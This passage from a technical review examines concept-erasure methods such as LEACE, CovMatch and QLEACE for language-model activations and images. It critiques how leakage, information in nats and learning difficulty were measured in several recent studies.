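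An edit that depends only on the activation cannot add information about a held-out example's label. If the unrestricted version started from CovMatch's output, as the paper describes, then that output still contained the label information and the probe had missed it. The gender result for Gemma-3-12B also suggests that a probe can miss label information, since leakage rose from 0.0 pp after LEACE to 6.7 pp after CovMatch.

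A change in scale is a likely cause. The update formula subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along the gradient of a trained probe. The unrestricted version fixes that multiple at about 29, which reverses the component's sign and makes it about 28 times larger. A weak signal that a small probe fails to detect becomes one of the largest features in the data. Deleting high-variance directions could have a similar but milder effect, because the remaining directions become relatively larger.

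The probe that scores the edits is also weaker than the one inside the eraser. The eraser's probe has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps, while the scoring probe has 128 units and trains for at most 200 steps, stopping early if it does not improve. In 12 of the 13 models, the scoring probe's accuracy on sycophancy after CovMatch matched the majority rate almost exactly. A probe gets this accuracy when it gives every input the majority label, either because there is nothing to learn or because it stopped training too soon.

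A high accuracy is therefore better evidence than a low one. The 14.8 pp of gender leakage after CovMatch shows that some gender information remained after two deletions, while the 0.3 pp for sycophancy could reflect either successful erasure or a weak probe. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage figures come from one probing procedure and do not guarantee that the label is unrecoverable.

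### From accuracy to nats

Accuracy is not information, but it does give a lower limit. If a classifier guesses a two-class label correctly with probability a, above one half, Fano's inequality says that

I(X;Z) ≥ H(Z) − h(a), where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

Applied to the probe accuracies, ignoring their sampling error, it gives these minimum amounts of label information:

| Model and label | Accuracy after LEACE | Minimum (nats) | Accuracy after CovMatch | Minimum (nats) |
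|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, sycophancy | 92.0% | 0.409 | 55.1% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, gender | 85.1% | 0.269 | 81.5% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, safety | 75.2% | 0.133 | 52.9% | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender | 70.9% | 0.087 | 68.4% | 0.066 |

The label entropy is about 0.69 nats in every row, so Mistral-7B's activations still carried well over half of the possible information about sycophancy after LEACE, even though the mean-only estimate J1 is then zero by construction.

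The same accuracies do not set an upper limit on the label information, because a better probe might be more accurate. The minimum of 0 for sycophancy after CovMatch therefore does not contradict the evidence that much more remained.

### Two directions or more?

Avitan and colleagues claim that deleting more than two covariance directions brings no benefit, and they cite the appendix table with the result for every model and label. That table compares erasers under different damage limits, but always with two directions, and no other table in the paper varies the number. The claim may be correct, but the published results do not support it.

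The leakage that survives CovMatch may come from the covariances, from higher moments, or from both. The covariances may still differ in other directions, including any with a large variance ratio that CovMatch passed over, and the classes may differ in higher moments, as in three-way parity. A probe restricted to squares and products would help to separate these cases, since it could succeed only by using the covariances. A neural-network probe can use every kind of difference, so its accuracy does not show which kind is present.

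The deleted directions can also carry label information in moments of every order. If a coordinate's variance and skewness both differ between classes, deleting it removes both differences. The drop in leakage after CovMatch therefore does not measure how much information the covariances held.

A second set of experiments used images. Avitan and colleagues took embeddings of celebrity photographs from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and erased 40 two-class facial attributes one at a time. Mean leakage fell only from 6.4 pp after LEACE to 5.1 pp after CovMatch. For the attributes with the most leakage, the two directions made almost no difference:

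| Attribute | Leakage after LEACE (pp) | After LEACE and CovMatch (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Male | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| Smiling | 30.3 | 26.7 |
| Heavy makeup | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Arched eyebrows | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| No beard | 7.0 | 1.7 |

The erasers had only 1,200 images to fit on, in 768 dimensions. The rarer class had at most 600 images, fewer than the number of dimensions, so its sample covariance was singular. CovMatch may have deleted poorly estimated directions. The test sets had 300 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of up to 3 pp.

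Several attributes, including baldness, pale skin and having a mustache, showed no leakage after LEACE alone. Leakage is a poor measure for labels like these if they are rare. Suppose 10% of examples belong to a Gaussian class with variance 1 and 90% to one with the same mean and variance 9. The wide class is more likely at every value of x, so the best classifier always guesses it and leakage is zero. The activation still carries 0.060 nats of information about the label, out of a possible 0.325.

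Deleting the two directions also damaged other information more than LEACE alone did. In the language-model experiments, accuracy on the preserved attribute fell by at most 1 pp in 38 of the 39 combinations after LEACE, but in only 30 after LEACE with CovMatch. For gender, accuracy on profession rose by an average of 0.2 pp after LEACE and fell by 1.6 pp when CovMatch followed. The worst drop was 8.7 pp, in Gemma-3-12B. CovMatch deletes only two of several thousand directions, but directions whose variance differs greatly between classes usually have high variance, and the highest-variance directions tend to contain much information besides the label.

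### What the iterative eraser adds

After LEACE and CovMatch, the iterative eraser runs for 60 rounds and retrains its probe every eight. Under a damage limit of 5 pp, average gender leakage fell from 14.8 pp to about zero, and average safety leakage fell from 11.5 pp to 0.2 pp. The scoring probe's accuracy fell to the majority rate in 34 of the 38 combinations that stayed within the limit.

CovMatch contributed little to the erasure. When Avitan and colleagues ran the iterative eraser directly after LEACE, the mean leakage at the loosest damage limit was 0.6 pp, compared with 0.0 pp when CovMatch was included. At the strictest limit, 1 pp, the version without CovMatch did slightly better, staying within the limit in 38 combinations with a leakage of 1.4 pp, compared with 33 combinations and 1.6 pp for the version with it. The iterative eraser can act on a difference whether or not it lies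 in the covariances, because the probe's gradient points along any difference that the probe has learned.

The iterative eraser's near-zero figures are somewhat optimistic because the paper scores every round on the test set and reports the one with leakage closest to zero on that set. Each score has a standard error of about 1 pp. If the true leakage were 2 pp in all 60 rounds and the errors were independent, there would be a 98% chance of at least one score falling within 0.5 pp of zero. The errors are correlated because every round uses the same test examples, so the effect is smaller, but it always favours the iterative eraser. LEACE and CovMatch each produce a single result, so their figures do not have this problem.

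For the face images, the result depended on which attributes the edit had to preserve. When it had to preserve the five attributes least correlated with being male, the iterative eraser removed all 37.3 pp of leakage about being male within a 5 pp damage limit. When it had to preserve the five most correlated attributes, such as wearing lipstick (correlation 0.80), the leakage stayed at 37.3 pp. No edit can fully hide a label and also preserve attributes that predict it.

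### Training new networks on erased images

Quirke and Belrose instead asked whether a network learns more slowly when the simple statistics of its training data no longer differ between classes. Earlier work, including Belrose's, had found that networks tend to learn from means and covariances before they use higher moments, so erasing class differences in means and covariances should slow learning.

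They used three sets of labelled images: CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers (SVHN). For each set they:

1. Edited the images with LEACE, QLEACE, ALF-QLEACE or the gradient-based optimizer that adjusts pixels directly.
2. Trained networks on the edited images from scratch, with five random seeds per configuration.
3. Measured the cross-entropy on validation images after training on progressively larger amounts of data.
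4. Added up the area under that curve, which they call the *prequential minimum description length* (MDL).

A high MDL means a network needs many examples to learn the labels. The networks ranged from plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in assumptions about image structure, to the convolutional networks LeNet and ConvNeXt V2 and the Swin V2 transformer. The table gives the MDL for CIFAR-10 with every pixel normalized to mean zero and variance one.

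| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE made learning harder for every network in the table. Its effect varied little with width or depth in the experiments, and widening a network beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 units did not help it learn the erased data faster.

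QLEACE made the labels hardest to learn for the MLP, as the theory of low-order statistics predicts, and by far the easiest for ConvNeXt. In ConvNeXt and Swin, the loss early in training was higher with QLEACE than with any other eraser. After about 16 epochs it dropped sharply and ended lower than for networks trained on unedited images. In Swin the high early loss outweighed the late drop, so its MDL was still higher than for unedited data.

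This late drop is the backfiring that label-dependent edits are prone to. It occurred on CIFARNet even in MLPs with two or three layers, so an attacker does not need a sophisticated network.

QLEACE needs an image's label to edit it, so the network's advantage would disappear on new images without labels. The low validation loss therefore does not mean that the network had become better at recognizing images. After editing, J2 would be zero on the images used to fit QLEACE, yet ConvNeXt learned the labels from them much faster than from the originals.

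The gradient-based optimizer never backfired, but in feedforward networks it raised the MDL much less than QLEACE did. Quirke and Belrose suggest that some quadratic information remained after the optimization. QLEACE may also have raised the MDL more because it damaged the images more. In their sample image of a ship, LEACE and the optimizer left the ship easy to recognize, while QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE made it harder to recognize. The training experiments include no control that damages images equally without removing label information, so an increase in MDL could reflect lost image detail as well as lost label statistics.

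### The puzzle of ALF-QLEACE

ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE and then deletes directions in which the class variances differ, which can only remove more label information. In most of the experiments, though, it slowed the learning of labels less than LEACE alone did.

Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the highest-variance directions partly normalizes the data, which often speeds up training. To test this, they normalized the pixels before erasure, which should have removed any such speedup. The results (table above) were ambiguous. ALF-QLEACE slowed training slightly more than LEACE did for the MLP and LeNet, but less for Swin, and ConvNeXt trained faster with it than on unedited images. For Swin, the difference between the two methods was smaller than the uncertainty of the ALF-QLEACE figure, which was 1.20.

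ConvNeXt's lower MDL must come from data that were easier to learn from, not from added label information. MDL depends on both how much information the data contain and how easily a given network extracts it. An edit that only removes information can make extraction easier or harder.

Quirke and Belrose conclude that practitioners should be cautious with quadratic erasure, and that LEACE reliably makes a feature harder to learn. The advice fits their results, but their stated reason is too broad. They write that all of their quadratic methods backfired, but they report no backfiring for the gradient-based optimizer in their results section, and ALF-QLEACE cannot inject label information. Its weakness is that it removes too little to have a consistent effect.

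### Frozen networks

Erasing training data differs from erasing the activations of a trained network, because only a network still in training can adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

The probing experiments on language models lie between the two. The language model stays fixed, but the probe trains on edited activations, so the measured leakage describes what an attacker could learn from them. It does not show whether the model uses the covariance information. Testing that requires putting the edited activations back into the model and observing its output.

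*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers some evidence from a steering experiment. It compares several ways to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B write less toxic text by editing its final-layer activations. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method until the continuations were about equally close in topic to their prompts. One method shifts only the class mean, and another, MiMiC, maps one class to the mean and covariance of the other.

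| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Mean only | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Mean and covariance (MiMiC) | 0.078 | 3.94 |

Matching the covariance as well as the mean reduced toxicity slightly more than matching the mean alone, and made the text slightly less fluent. The comparison used the mean shift at 1.5 times its normal strength and MiMiC at half strength, so neither edit matched the moments exactly. The result suggests that the covariances have a small effect on what this model writes.

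A second, much weaker piece of evidence comes from a reader's comment on a post about AI agents inventing new erasers. The post was by d_model, a group that trains agents to do interpretability research. The reader had removed the difference between the mean activations of two structural classes, helices and strands, in ESM-2, a language model for proteins. A further edit modelled on QLEACE then caused a 2% drop in the likelihood that ESM-2 assigned to the correct amino acids. The reader concluded that the model uses the shapes of the classes' distributions, but didn't mention testing a random edit of the same size, so the drop could also come from general damage.

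### No estimate in nats

None of these studies computes J2, or any other estimate of label information in nats, before and after an edit. Avitan and colleagues report probe accuracy, and Quirke and Belrose report cross-entropy and MDL.

Simai and colleagues train an encoder whose output should be independent of the label, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activation from that output and the label. They test for independence with classifiers and with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence that, for suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent. On BERT's encodings of biographies, classifiers predicted gender from the encoder's output about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. Unlike J2, HSIC can detect differences in moments of every order. But its value depends on the kernel and on the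 scale of the activations, as Simai and colleagues note when comparing it with mutual information, so it cannot be read as an amount of information.

The experiment on 13 language models also had too few examples to calculate J2 directly. With 7,200 examples in two equal classes, sampling error alone would give a J2 of about 28 nats in the smallest model's 896 dimensions. In the largest model, each class has fewer examples than dimensions, so J2 has no finite value. To keep the expected sampling bias below 0.05 nats, an auditor would have to project the activations to 37 dimensions.
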